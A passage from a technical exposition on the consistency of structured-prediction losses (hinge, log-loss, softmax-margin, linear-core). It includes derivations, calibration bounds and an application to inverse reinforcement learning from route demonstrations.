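| letter (26 classes) | 14.6% | 13.2% | 13.5% |
| satimage (6 classes) | 12.2% | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| segment (7 classes) | 6.64% | 6.43% | 6.09% |
| vehicle (4 classes) | 24.6% | 25.1% | 24.0% |
| ocr (handwritten words) | 16.2% | 16.3% | 16.2% |

The max-min loss had a lower average error than the hinge on five of the seven classification data sets, tied on one and was slightly worse on one. This is consistent with the theory, but the differences are small and the published averages have no standard deviations. On letter, the gap of 1.1 percentage points is about 33 of the 3,000 test examples in each split. On iris, the random field's advantage of 0.25 percentage points over the other two methods is about one prediction out of 420 across all the splits.

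Consistency may not explain the gaps either. Nowak-Vila and colleagues also tested ordinal regression with the absolute difference as the cost, for which the hinge is consistent. The max-min loss still had the lower average on three of five data sets, including 0.160 against 0.167 on stocks. The same unknown cause could explain some of its advantage in classification.

Random fields had lower errors than the max-min loss on four of the seven classification data sets, so the experiments give little reason to prefer the max-min loss to log-loss when the cost is 0-1. The three methods are practically tied on the handwritten words, the only sequences in the comparison. Most of these words are probably legible enough for one reading to have a clear majority, so the hinge's inconsistency would rarely matter. A better test would use inputs on which careful annotators often disagree.

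## What happens to consistency between log-loss and the hinge?

A family of losses with one parameter, β, connects log-loss to the structured hinge. Under the 0-1 cost, every loss in the family with a finite β is Fisher consistent. But as β grows, the losses approach the Crammer-Singer loss, which is not Fisher consistent. When no label has a majority, the best label's lead shrinks in proportion to 1/β and vanishes in the limit.

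### The softmax-margin family

The losses in the family are

S_β(v, y) = (1/β) log Σ_y' exp(β(v_y' + L(y', y))) - v_y.

The first term is a smooth approximation to the maximum in the structured hinge. It is never below the maximum and exceeds it by at most (log K)/β when there are K outputs, so S_β tends to the hinge as β grows. With 10^20 taggings, log K is about 46, so β must be about 460 to guarantee a difference of at most 0.1.

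Setting β = 1 in the formula gives the softmax-margin loss, and also removing the cost gives log-loss. Gimpel and Smith (2010) named the softmax-margin loss in *Softmax-Margin CRFs* and described it for structured models in general. They credit the idea to speech recognition researchers. Povey and colleagues had used a special case in 2008, and Sha and Saul had used a similar loss in 2006.

If p is the softmax of the scores, the softmax-margin loss equals

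-log p_y + log Σ_y' p_y' exp(L(y', y)).

The first term is the ordinary log-loss. By Jensen's inequality, the second is at least the expected cost of an output drawn from p. When the cost is a sum over the same parts as the scores, training with this loss takes no more computation than training a conditional random field, because the cost can be added to the part scores.

Hazan and Urtasun (2010), in *A Primal-Dual Message-Passing Algorithm for Approximated Large Scale Structured Prediction*, studied the whole family, writing ε for 1/β. They call the case ε = 1 a conditional random field, but their formula keeps the task cost, so the loss is softmax-margin rather than ordinary log-loss. Osokin and colleagues list both papers under hybrids of the hinge and log-loss.

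A separate line of work on classification, led by Zhihua Zhang (not the Zhang of the 2004 paper on the Crammer-Singer loss), uses a temperature in the same way. *Coherence Functions for Multicategory Margin-Based Classification Methods* (Zhang, Jordan and colleagues, 2009) proposed a loss that is closely related to the multinomial log-likelihood and becomes a multiclass hinge at zero temperature. *Coherence Functions with Applications in Large-Margin Classification Methods* (Zhang, 2012) covers the version that connects the binary hinge to logistic regression.

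### The minimiser under the 0-1 cost

We can derive the minimiser for the 0-1 cost directly. Let a = softmax(βv) and c = e^β. In the sum inside the logarithm, the cost multiplies the term of every wrong label by c and leaves the observed label's term alone. The loss therefore depends only on a_y:

S_β(v, y) = (1/β) log((c - (c - 1)a_y) / a_y).

The expected loss is the average of this expression under q. Setting its gradient to zero, with the a_j constrained to sum to 1, gives

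q_j proportional to a_j(c - (c - 1)a_j).

The loss is convex in the scores, so any scores that satisfy this condition minimise it. If every label has positive probability, the minimising scores are unique up to an added constant. The score of a label with probability zero falls without limit, as with log-loss.

To check that the scores rank the labels correctly, take two labels i and j. The difference between the right-hand sides for i and j is

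(a_i - a_j)(c - (c - 1)(a_i + a_j)).

Because a_i + a_j is at most 1, the second factor is at least c - (c - 1) = 1. So q_i > q_j exactly when a_i > a_j, which holds exactly when v_i > v_j. The highest-scoring label is therefore the most probable one for every q, every finite β and any number of labels.

The scores also determine the probabilities. Dividing by the total gives

q_j = a_j(c - (c - 1)a_j) / (c - (c - 1) Σ_k a_k²).

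This conversion matters because the softmax of the scores does not equal q. Gimpel and Smith list a probabilistic interpretation among the advantages of softmax-margin, but under the 0-1 cost the softmax overstates the probability of the most likely label. For q = (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and β = 1, it gives the first label a probability of 0.71 instead of 0.6.

The exaggeration grows with β. Multiplying S_β by β and writing u for βv turns it into a softmax-margin loss with scores u and a cost β times as large. Raising β is therefore the same as raising the cost's weight, a weight that practitioners often tune. Gimpel and Smith tried weights of 1, 5, 10 and 20 and chose 5 on their development data. With the 0-1 cost and β = 5, a label with probability 0.6 would get a softmax value of 0.987.

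### How the signal fades

For q = (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), labels 2 and 3 have equal scores at the minimum. Let r be the ratio a_1/a_2. The condition for the minimum becomes a quadratic equation,

3r² + 2cr - 4(c + 1) = 0,

and the lead of label 1 is (log r)/β. As β grows, c grows too, and the terms that contain c dominate. They give 2r = 4, so r tends to 2 and a tends to (0.5, 0.25, 0.25). The lead is then about (log 2)/β, which shrinks to zero.

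| Loss | Lead of label 1 | Smallest excess loss at which a wrong label can tie |
|---|---|---|
| Log-loss | 0.288 | 0.0072 |
| β = 1 (softmax-margin) | 0.404 | 0.0130 |
| β = 2 | 0.263 | 0.0095 |
| β = 5 | 0.136 | 0.0052 |
| β = 10 | 0.069 | 0.0027 |
| β = 100 | 0.007 | 0.0003 |
| Crammer-Singer | 0 | 0 |

The last column shows how close to the minimum expected loss training has to get to guarantee that label 1 is ranked first. A fit within 0.001 of the minimum is close enough at β = 10 but not at β = 100.

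With three labels and no majority, the limit of a has a simple form. For large c, the condition for the minimum becomes q_j proportional to a_j(1 - a_j). Since 1 - a_1 = a_2 + a_3, this makes 1 - 2q_1 proportional to a_2 a_3, and likewise for the other labels. It follows that

a_j is proportional to 1/(1 - 2q_j).

The values of a therefore still depend on all three probabilities, however large β is. For q = (0.4, 0.35, 0.25), a tends to (0.48, 0.32, 0.19) as β grows. The formula fails when some q_j reaches 1/2, which is the majority threshold of the Crammer-Singer loss.

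Above the threshold, the lead tends to a positive limit as β grows. For q = (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), it falls from 1.60 at β = 1 to 1.004 at β = 5 and tends to 1, the Crammer-Singer value. For q = (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), where every lead from 0 to 1 minimises the Crammer-Singer loss, the lead tends to 1/2.

These limits agree with a general result from Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014). *Multicategory large margin classification methods* constructs smooth versions of three common multiclass hinges and shows that, as the temperature approaches zero, the minimisers of each smooth version tend to minimisers of the corresponding hinge. The limit may not preserve the ranking of the labels, however, because labels with different scores can become tied.

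Multiplying the scores by β would keep the lead for q = (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) near log 2, but the lead for q = (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) would grow in proportion to β. The leads for inputs without a majority would therefore still shrink relative to the leads for inputs with one. This does no harm with unlimited data and unrestricted scores, since any positive lead is enough to decode correctly.

### Other task costs

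The recovery of q extends to every symmetric cost, but the guarantee for highest-score decoding does not. When y is the observed output, let P(y'|y) be the softmax of β(v_y' + L(y', y)) over y'. The slope of the expected loss is zero when

Σ_y q_y P(y'|y) = q_y' for every y'.

In other words, q is a stationary distribution of the Markov chain that moves from y to y' with probability P(y'|y). Every move has positive probability, so the chain has only one stationary distribution, and the scores determine q.

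To find it, consider the table with entries a_y a_y' exp(βL(y, y')), divided by their total. Dividing a row by its sum gives the probabilities P(y'|y). Because the table is symmetric, its row sums equal its column sums, so the row sums satisfy the stationarity condition. Therefore

q_y is proportional to a_y Σ_y' a_y' exp(βL(y, y')).

For the 0-1 cost, this is the earlier formula. For any symmetric cost, we can recover q from the scores and then choose the prediction with the lowest expected cost. The argument assumes that every output has its own score, so it does not cover models that only score parts.

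The table is also a coupling of q with itself, as in the transport formula for the hinge. It maximises the expected cost plus 1/β times the coupling's entropy. As β grows, the entropy matters less and the coupling approaches one that maximises the expected cost alone. Hazan and Urtasun give a related dual for regularised training, with the same trade-off between expected cost and entropy.

Highest-score decoding can fail for costs other than 0-1. In the earlier example with two binary parts, 00 is the most probable output, but 10 is the best prediction under the Hamming cost. At β = 1, the softmax of the minimising scores is about 0.39 for 00, 0.35 for 10 and 0.26 for 11, so highest-score decoding picks 00. The output 10 gets the highest score only when β exceeds about 1.5. It also gets the highest score with the hinge.

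No finite β removes this problem for all distributions. Take a film rating of one, two or three stars, with the number of stars off as the cost. The hinge is consistent for this cost. Now suppose that one and two stars tie for the highest score at the minimum of S_β, each with softmax value x, while three stars has a smaller value z. The formula for q makes

q_1 - q_2 - q_3 proportional to -(2e^β xz + z²).

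This is negative, so one star has a probability below 1/2. A similar calculation shows the same for three stars, so two stars is the only best guess. If we raise the score of one star very slightly, q changes slightly and two stars is still best, but one star now has the highest score. Smoothing the hinge therefore makes it consistent for the 0-1 cost but no longer consistent for ratings, unless the decoding rule takes the cost into account.

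One useful exception is when the cost counts wrong parts and the model scores each part separately. S_β then splits into one loss per part, as the hinge does. Each of these losses has the 0-1 cost, so highest-score decoding picks the most probable value of every part.

### Dropping the cost before taking the limit

The order of the two steps matters. If we remove the cost first, the loss at finite β is

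(1/β) log Σ_y' exp(βv_y') - v_y = -(1/β) log a_y.

This is log-loss with rescaled scores, an instance of the temperature scaling that Blondel and colleagues prove for all Fenchel-Young losses. Its minimising scores are those of log-loss divided by β, so for q = (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) the lead is 0.288/β. The loss is still consistent for the 0-1 cost at every finite β, but as β grows it tends to

max_y' v_y' - v_y,

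which Blondel and colleagues list as the perceptron loss. It is never negative, and it is zero for every observed output when all the scores are zero. All-zero scores therefore minimise the expected loss whatever q is. In reward learning, a reward of zero for every plan would fit any set of demonstrations perfectly.

The perceptron loss fails more severely than the Crammer-Singer loss. Its expected value is zero only if every output that can occur has the highest score. Even for q = (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), all three labels must tie at the minimum, whereas minimizing the Crammer-Singer loss gives the first label a lead of 1. The hinge's cost term creates this margin, and without it a tie has zero loss.

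The structured perceptron algorithm can still learn something useful, because it updates the weights after each mistake and its result depends on those updates as well as on the loss. It nevertheless came last in Gimpel and Smith's comparison of seven training methods. The task was to find names of people, places and organisations, along with other names, in English news articles. These are four of the test scores, where F1 combines the share of predicted names that are correct with the share of true names found:

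| Training method | Test F1 |
|---|---|
| Softmax-margin | 85.84 |
| Log-loss | 85.46 |
| Structured hinge | 85.28 |
| Structured perceptron | 83.98 |

Softmax-margin's advantage over each of the other three methods was statistically significant. Softmax-margin was not distinguishable from three further methods that also used the Hamming cost, two of them based on minimising the model's expected cost. The result supports including the cost in training but is weak evidence about consistency, because training used the Hamming cost and evaluation used F1.

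Hazan and Urtasun varied the temperature ε on a 10 × 10 black-and-white image with 20% of the pixels flipped at random. Their approximate method misclassified 2 pixels in total at each positive ε they tried, from 1 down to 0.01 (β = 100). When they trained with ε = 0.01 but predicted with ε = 1, the errors rose to 10. Their prediction rule depends on the scale of the scores, so scores fitted at a low temperature can be too small to use at a higher one.

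Smoothing also made training more reliable. At ε = 0, their algorithm stopped with a gap of 1.3 between its upper and lower bounds on the optimal objective, compared with 10^(-5) for positive ε. The coordinate-by-coordinate updates can get stuck at the hinge's kinks, which the smooth losses do not have.

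## Does consistency matter with limited data and limited models?

In practice, training stops near the minimum, the data are finite and the model can represent only some score functions, so none of the assumptions behind Fisher consistency holds. Consistency is still useful, but how useful depends on how quickly the task cost improves as the loss approaches its minimum. Some task costs improve so slowly that an inconsistent loss may be the better choice.

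### From excess loss to excess cost

The calibration function ζ measures this speed. Consider all scores v and distributions q for which the decoded output has an expected task cost at least ε above the lowest possible. ζ(ε) is the smallest excess of the conditional risk C(v, q) over its minimum among these pairs. If a fit's conditional risk exceeds the minimum by less than ζ(ε), its excess task cost is below ε. Osokin and colleagues extend this guarantee to averages over inputs, using a convex lower bound on ζ when ζ is not convex. For the usual losses, consistency means that ζ(ε) is positive for every positive ε.

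Suppose there are two labels with the 0-1 cost, and the better label has probability (1 + ε)/2, so choosing the other one raises the error rate by ε. Among the scores that permit this mistake, those at the boundary v = 0 have the lowest surrogate risk. The hinge's conditional risk is 1 there and 1 - ε at its minimum, so ζ(ε) = ε. For the logistic loss, ζ(ε) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true distribution to an even split, which is about ε²/2.

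| Excess error rate to rule out | Hinge loss must be within | Logistic loss must be within |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00005 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0000005 |

For the hinge, the excess error is at most the excess loss (linear transfer). For the logistic loss, it is at most the square root of twice the excess loss (square-root transfer). The bounds differ because of the shape of the conditional risk near a tie. The logistic risk is curved at its minimum, so a small move away from the minimum raises the risk very little, whereas the hinge risk is a straight line from v = 0 to v = 1.

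But the hinge is harder to minimise. Mohri and Zhong list the standard worst-case rates. After T steps, subgradient descent on a loss with kinks is within about 1/√T of the minimum, gradient descent on a smooth loss is within about 1/T, and Nesterov's accelerated version is within about 1/T². If all the constants are 1, guaranteeing an excess error of at most 0.01 takes 10,000 steps with the hinge and 20,000 with the logistic loss, though acceleration cuts the latter to about 140. So the hinge's better transfer roughly offsets its slower optimisation, but acceleration gives the logistic loss the advantage. A smooth loss with the hinge's transfer would need 100 steps, or 10 with acceleration.

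These rates are only a rough guide, since the speed of optimization depends on more than smoothness. *Any-stepsize Gradient Descent for Separable Data under Fenchel-Young Losses* (Bao, Sakaue and Takezawa, 2025) studies data that a linear classifier can separate perfectly. For one loss that reaches zero at a finite margin, gradient descent brings the loss within δ of zero in a number of steps of order δ^(-1/3), compared with the usual δ^(-1).

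The square-root bound is also a worst case, reached when two labels are nearly tied. If every input has a label with probability at least 0.9, a wrong prediction raises the conditional log-loss by at least 0.37, so log-loss also has a linear bound, with excess error at most 2.2 times the excess log-loss.

Square-root transfer also does not mean that log-loss needs more data. Suppose a model sees n labels for a single input and can choose any score. Hinge loss and log-loss then both lead to the most common label in the sample, so they make the same mistakes. The excess log-loss is typically about 1/(2n), so the bound on excess error is about 1/√n, the ordinary scale of sampling error.

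### When there are exponentially many outputs

Osokin and colleagues asked how the calibration function behaves when the number of outputs, k, is very large. They analysed a quadratic surrogate,

S(v, y) = (1/2k) Σ_y' (v_y' + L(y', y))².

The surrogate's minimiser scores each output by minus its expected task cost, so choosing the highest-scoring output is consistent for every task cost. The factor 1/k keeps the loss moderate as the number of outputs grows.

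For the 0-1 cost, ζ(ε) = ε²/4k. Suppose two outputs have probabilities (1 + ε)/2 and (1 - ε)/2. Their optimal scores differ by ε, so moving each by ε/2 creates a tie. Only two of the k terms change, and their squares sum to ε²/2. Multiplying by the factor 1/2k gives ε²/4k. With 20 binary parts there are about a million outputs, and ruling out an excess cost of 0.1 requires a loss within 2.4 × 10^(-9) of its minimum. With the 10^20 taggings of the earlier example, the loss must be within 2.5 × 10^(-23) of its minimum, which is far below the rounding error of ordinary computer arithmetic.

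For the Hamming cost, ζ(ε) is much larger if each output's score is a sum of scores for its parts. With T binary parts, it is ε²/8T, which is about 6 × 10^(-5) for 20 parts and an excess cost of 0.1. Changing the score of one part changes every output's score, so the change is no longer diluted by the factor 1/k. This improvement requires both the Hamming cost and the summed scores. If every output has its own score, ζ(ε) is at most ε²/2k even for the Hamming cost.

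Osokin and colleagues also convert ζ into a number of training steps. If the model class contains a minimiser of the expected loss, stochastic gradient descent achieves an expected excess cost below ε after

4D²M² / ζ(ε)²

steps, where D bounds the size of the best weights and M the typical size of a gradient. Each step uses a fresh example, so this is also a bound on the amount of data. (It is an upper bound, and learning may be faster.) With their estimates of D and M, it grows as k⁴ for the 0-1 cost and as T⁸ for the Hamming cost. For 20 binary parts, that is about 10^24 against 3 × 10^10, before the other constants. Neither number is practical, but only the first is exponential in the length of the output.

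The factor of k in ζ comes from the quadratic loss, not from consistency in general. With log-loss, if the fitted probabilities p rank a wrong output first, the absolute differences between p and q must add up to at least ε. By Pinsker's inequality, the excess log-loss is then at least ε²/2, however many outputs there are. Nowak-Vila and colleagues also prove a quadratic bound for random fields. But a model with a separate score for each of 10^20 outputs still has to learn every score, which affects the other constants in the step count.

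### When an inconsistent loss may be better

An inconsistent surrogate can still rule out large mistakes. Osokin and colleagues call a surrogate consistent up to level η if ζ(ε) is positive for every ε above η. Minimising such a surrogate may leave an excess task loss of at most η.

By this definition, the Crammer-Singer loss with three or more labels is consistent up to level 1/2. For q = (1/2, 1/2, 0), a three-way tie minimises the loss, so decoding may pick the label that never occurs, at an excess cost of 1/2. A larger excess cost is possible only if some label has a majority, and then ζ(ε) = 2ε - 1. Consistency up to level 1/2 guarantees only that the error rate is within 50 percentage points of the best, which is too weak to be much use.

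Other cases are more favourable. Suppose a program has to identify one of a million products, divided equally into ten categories. The wrong category costs 1, and the wrong product in the right category costs 0.04. Scoring every product separately is consistent, but ζ(ε) for the quadratic surrogate is then of order ε²/1,000,000. Giving all products in a category the same score is inconsistent, because ζ(ε) is zero up to ε = 0.02, but above that it is of order (ε - 0.02)²/10.

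To guarantee an excess cost of at most 0.1, the consistent approach must bring its loss within about 10^(-8) of the minimum, while the inconsistent one only needs to come within about 6 × 10^(-4). However, the second model cannot tell products in a category apart, which can raise the cost by up to 0.04. When training is limited, that tradeoff seems worthwhile. This argument compares worst-case bounds, so it shows that an inconsistent loss can have the better guarantee, but training with it may not give better predictions on a particular data set.

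In this example the inconsistency comes from restricting the scores. The lower bound that Osokin and colleagues proved for general costs does not account for such intermediate levels of consistency. Struminsky, Lacoste-Julien and Osokin (2018) derived one that does in *Quantifying Learning Guarantees for Convex but Inconsistent Surrogates*. They applied it to classification with a tree-structured cost and to ranking by mean average precision, and found the same trade-off between accuracy and computation.

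### Guarantees within a model class

Another line of work, which also covers preference data, drops the assumption of unrestricted scores. An H-consistency bound compares a predictor with the best one in the class H that the model can represent. In simplified form, it is

(excess task cost within H) + (gap for the task cost) ≤ Γ[(excess loss within H) + (gap for the loss)],

where Γ is an increasing function such as a constant multiple or a square root. The minimizability gap is the lowest average loss of any function in H, minus the average that would result from picking the best function in H separately for each input. It is zero if a single function is best everywhere.

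The earlier classifier with score wx and no intercept shows why the gap matters. Choosing w separately for each input would give an error rate of 0.28, but the best single w gives 0.40, a gap of 0.12. For log-loss, the values are 0.589 and 0.674, a gap of 0.085. Minimising log-loss brings the excess log-loss within the class to zero, but the resulting error rate is 0.60, which is 0.20 above the best in the class. The bound still holds, since 0.20 + 0.12 is less than √(2 × 0.085), or about 0.41, but it does not guarantee the best error rate in the class.

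Mohri and Zhong say that H-consistency bounds are strictly stronger than bounds over all functions, and that they guarantee performance competitive with the best predictor in the class even when the model is misspecified. This seems to overstate their theorems, which assume that the class can produce any score at each input taken alone. For such a class, the excess within the class plus the gap equals the excess over all functions, so the two kinds of bound coincide. The classifier wx satisfies their assumption at both of its inputs, and their loss would also give it a negative weight and an error rate of 0.60.

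### Smooth losses with linear transfer

Until recently, linear transfer for convex losses seemed to require kinks, like those in the hinge and max-min losses. *Establishing Linear Surrogate Regret Bounds for Convex Smooth Losses* (Cao, Bao and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier results that suggested this. Frongillo and Waggoner had proved that a smooth loss has square-root transfer at best if it is strongly convex near the decision boundary. Mahdavi and co-authors had found that a loss between the hinge and the logistic loss involves a trade-off between optimisation and generalisation unless the data satisfy strong assumptions.

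Cao and colleagues avoid the trade-off with what they call convolutional Fenchel-Young losses. The new loss can add the Shannon entropy H(p), which gives log-loss, to the lowest expected task cost H_L(p), which gives the max-min loss:

S(v, y) = max_p [H(p) + H_L(p) + v·p] - v_y.

The entropy makes the loss smooth, and the cost term gives it linear transfer. If z is the only best prediction and every output can occur, the optimal score of output y is the log-loss score, log q_y, plus the max-min score, -L(z, y), up to a constant. For q = (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) and the 0-1 cost, label 1 leads by 1.288, of which 0.288 comes from log-loss and 1 from the cost. A wrong label can tie with label 1 only if the excess loss is at least 0.057, compared with 0.007 for log-loss.

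To prove the linear bound, Cao and colleagues rewrite the loss as a minimum over random predictions:

S(v, y) = min_π log Σ_y' exp(v_y' + L(π, y')) - v_y,

where L(π, y') is the expected cost of drawing a prediction from π when y' occurs. For the minimising π, the excess loss is a Kullback-Leibler divergence plus the average excess task cost of predictions drawn from π. The divergence is never negative, so a random prediction from π has an expected excess cost no greater than the excess loss. Always choosing the most probable prediction under π multiplies the bound by at most the number of possible predictions. For the Hamming cost on T binary parts, a suitable choice of π reduces this factor from 2^T to T + 1.

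The loss also recovers the true probabilities, and for the 0-1 cost with Shannon entropy, decoding just picks the output with the highest score. However, each gradient requires finding π, which takes only a sort for the 0-1 cost but means solving a separate optimisation problem for most others. The paper is purely theoretical, so whether the better transfer helps in practice is an open question.

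### Linear-core losses

Mohri and Zhong propose a more direct construction. Their one-sided logistic version is a function of the margin u:

φ(u) = 1 + 2 log 2 - u, for u ≤ 1,

φ(u) = 2 log(1 + exp(1 - u)), for u > 1.

The two pieces have the same value and slope at u = 1, so there is no kink. With two labels, the excess error is at most the excess loss, because the loss, like the hinge, is linear around zero. If the linear part extends only from -τ to τ, the bound is weaker by a factor of 1/τ, and as τ shrinks the loss reverts to square-root transfer.

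For more than two labels, Mohri and Zhong sum φ over all rivals of the observed label, as the Weston-Watkins hinge does, and state that the same linear bound holds. This theorem is false as stated. Its proof assumes that one score vector can give every pair of labels its best margin. For q = (0.4, 0.35, 0.25), the best margin is 1.25 between labels 1 and 2, 1.59 between labels 2 and 3, and 1.79 between labels 1 and 3. No scores achieve all three, since the first two margins would have to add up to the third.

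A counterexample uses the same q and the scores (1.69, 1.69, 0), with label 2 raised very slightly. The excess 0-1 cost is 0.05, but the excess loss is only about 0.027, whereas the theorem requires at least 0.05. For q = (0.38, 0.37, 0.25), the same scores have an excess cost of 0.01 and an excess loss of about 0.0011. The excess cost is 5 times smaller and the excess loss is 25 times smaller, so the excess cost again scales as the square root of the excess loss. The Weston-Watkins hinge leaves labels 1 and 2 tied for both distributions, so only the curved part of the new loss separates them. The theorem for structured outputs includes the 0-1 cost as a special case, so it fails too.

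The experiments do not depend on these theorems. In the first, Mohri and Zhong trained a ResNet-18 image classifier for 50 epochs on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They corrupted between 20% and 60% of the training labels, making errors more likely for ambiguous images. The baselines were log-loss and generalised cross-entropy, a loss for noisy labels that they tuned separately at each noise level. These are some of the test accuracies:

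| Corrupted labels | Log-loss | Generalised cross-entropy | Linear-core |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 83.20% | 83.23% | 84.24% |
| 30% | 77.83% | 77.90% | 80.52% |
| 40% | 72.88% | 72.93% | 75.49% |
| 60% | 37.50% | 37.57% | 39.86% |

The gain of about 2.6 percentage points appears at 30% and 40% noise. Mohri and Zhong attribute it to the constant slope below a margin of 1, which limits how much training can adjust the decision boundary to mislabelled images. This explanation is plausible, but it describes an effect of finite training that has little to do with consistency. The Weston-Watkins hinge has the same constant slope, so it would have been a useful comparison. The published table has no error bars.

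The second experiment compared training times on artificial sequences of 20 positions. The structured support vector machine ran the Viterbi algorithm at every step, which is slow when there are many labels, while the linear-core method estimated its gradient from randomly sampled outputs. With 400 possible labels per position, the linear-core method processed a batch 23 times as fast. In a separate run with 200 labels, it reached an error below 0.35 in under 10 seconds, while the support vector machine took about 250 seconds.

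Most of this speedup probably comes from sampling, not smoothness. Randomly sampling outputs gives an unbiased gradient for any loss that is a sum over outputs, including a sum of hinges, but not for a maximum. Mohri and Zhong also prove that the variance of the sampled gradient does not grow with the number of outputs, but they prove this for the average over outputs, while their consistency theorem is for the sum. Dividing the sum by the number of outputs, k, also divides the calibration function by k, which brings back the scale problem that Osokin and colleagues identified.

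## What reward does each loss recover from noisy or conflicting demonstrations?

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that explains the plans people chose. This reward can be used to predict the plan with the lowest expected task cost in situations like those in the data, or to learn what the demonstrators value so that a planner can pursue it in new situations. Fisher consistency concerns only the first use. When demonstrators disagree, the rewards fitted by the structured hinge depend heavily on the task cost, and sometimes every plan gets the same reward. Log-loss recovers how often people choose each plan, but the reward can be inferred from these frequencies only if the assumed model of how people choose is right.

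### Two ways to fit a route planner

Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, train a robot's route planner from example routes. They divide a map into cells and describe each cell by features, such as its colour in a satellite image. A route y has feature totals f(y) and reward w·f(y), where training chooses the weights w. For a demonstrated route y, the training loss is

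max_y' [w·f(y') + L(y', y)] - w·f(y),

plus a penalty on large weights. This is the structured hinge with v_y = w·f(y). The cost L(y', y) counts the cells that y' visits and y does not. Each training step adds this cost to the reward map and runs an ordinary planner to find the best route y'. It then shifts the weights towards the features of y and away from those of y'.

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Ziebart, Maas and colleagues keep the linear reward but assume that people choose route y with probability proportional to exp(w·f(y)). This model is a conditional random field over routes, so it has the highest-entropy property described earlier, and fitting it by maximum likelihood minimises log-loss. Each step again shifts the weights towards the demonstrated features, but away from the average features of all routes, with each route weighted by its current probability.

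The two papers also differ in their aims. Ratliff and colleagues want to imitate behaviour and take no position on whether a real reward produced it. Their main performance guarantee assumes that some weights make every demonstrated route score higher than each alternative by at least that alternative's loss. No weights can do that if two people take different routes on the same map.

Ziebart and colleagues object that the margin method has significant drawbacks when no reward makes the demonstrated behaviour clearly better than the alternatives. They expect this to happen often, because people make mistakes and planners leave out things that people care about. The majority condition makes the objection more precise, because occasional mistakes need not change the ranking as long as one route keeps a majority.

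### Three routes

Suppose drivers take routes A, B and C with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the same as the labels in the earlier example. With the 0-1 cost, the hinge again gives all three routes the same reward, while log-loss gives A a higher reward than B or C by log(4/3), about 0.29.

A cost based on overlap can change the reward that the hinge loss recovers. Suppose each route has ten segments and the cost is the number of predicted segments that the driver did not use. If every route can have its own score, the rewards at the minimum are as follows, with the lowest reward in each row set to zero.

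| Overlap between routes | Expected cost of A, B, C | Hinge rewards of A, B, C | Log-loss rewards of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shared segments | 6, 7, 7 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.29, 0, 0 |
| B and C share eight segments | 6, 4.6, 4.6 | 0, 8, 8 | 0.29, 0, 0 |
| B shares five segments with A and the other five with C | 4.5, 3.5, 5.5 | 0, 5, 0 | 0.29, 0, 0 |

In the first row the cost is ten times the 0-1 cost, so the tie remains. The penalty on large weights then favours a reward of zero everywhere. Ratliff and colleagues criticise ordinary inverse reinforcement learning for allowing this reward, because it makes every plan optimal.

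In the second row, B and C are nearly the same route, and 60% of drivers take one of them. Either is a better prediction than A, and the hinge ranks both above it. But if the probabilities of B and C change to 0.35 and 0.25, B becomes the only best prediction, and the hinge still gives B and C equal rewards. The mistake is small, since the expected loss from predicting C is only 0.2 segments higher than from predicting B.

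In the third row, B lies between A and C, so the three routes form a chain and the hinge is consistent, correctly predicting B. Log-loss also predicts B if the decoding rule takes the cost into account.

The rewards still differ, which matters if we use them in a new situation. Suppose roadworks close B in the third row. The hinge rewards then rank A and C equally. If drivers choose by a softmax, the log-loss rewards correctly predict that A gets 4/7 of the traffic, or 57%. The hinge rewards give the best plan for the original situation but don't capture the drivers' preferences between A and C.

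The cost in maximum margin planning has a further quirk when routes differ in length. Let 40% of drivers take a ten-segment route and 60% take a separate route of twenty segments. Predicting the short route costs 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average, and predicting the long one costs 0.4 × 20 = 8, so the short route is the best prediction. If the short route's reward is higher by d, the expected hinge loss for d between -10 and 20 is

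0.4(20 - d) + 0.6(10 + d) = 14 + 0.2d.

The minimum is at d = -10, so the hinge selects the long route. It is therefore inconsistent here, even with two routes and a clear majority. Counting mismatches in both directions makes the cost symmetric and removes the disagreement. Dividing each example's loss by the length of the demonstrated route, a weighting that Ratliff and colleagues allow, also removes it.

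Ratliff and colleagues squared the hinge term in their experiments. Squaring does not break the tie at 40%, 30% and 30%, but it makes a majority route's lead depend on the size of the majority. With the 0-1 cost, a route with probability q above 1/2 leads by 2q - 1, which is 0.2 at 60% and 0.8 at 90%.

### A comparison on taxi routes

Ziebart and colleagues compared the two methods on real, imperfect demonstrations. They recorded 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks and more than 100,000 miles, and described the roads by 22 features such as road type, speed and turns. They fitted each model on a fifth of the usable trips, then used it to predict the routes of 7,403 other trips from their starts and destinations.

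| Method | Average share of distance matched | Trips with at least 90% matched |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% |
| Softmax at each junction | 77.74% | 50.75% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% |

Maximum entropy was significantly better than every other method. The measure of success, shared distance, is close to the loss that maximum margin planning normally uses in training. The maximum entropy model was trained without that loss and predicted its most probable route, so a decoding rule based on overlap might have increased its lead.

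The result favours log-loss on noisy demonstrations, but it does not show that inconsistency caused the gap. Ziebart and colleagues do not report how often one route had a majority, and they sped up the maximum entropy model by training it on a limited set of reasonably good routes. They also fitted one "collective" reward to all 25 drivers, so we can learn little from the experiment about how much the drivers' preferences differed.

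### When min-max and maximum likelihood agree

Some methods based on log-loss look more like the hinge, because they compare each demonstration with the best competing plan. Their loss is

max_π [expected reward of π + (1/β) × entropy of π] - reward of the demonstration,

where π is a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A learner chooses the reward to minimise this maximum, so the method is called min-max reward learning. It is the basis of maximum causal entropy, which Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, introduced for settings where information arrives as the person acts. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called it the most popular formulation of inverse reinforcement learning.

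For a single choice among plans with scores v, the maximum equals (1/β) log Σ_y exp(βv_y), so the loss is the rescaled log-loss we got by dropping the task cost from the softmax-margin family. Although it contains a maximum, it is not the structured hinge, because it has no margin term.

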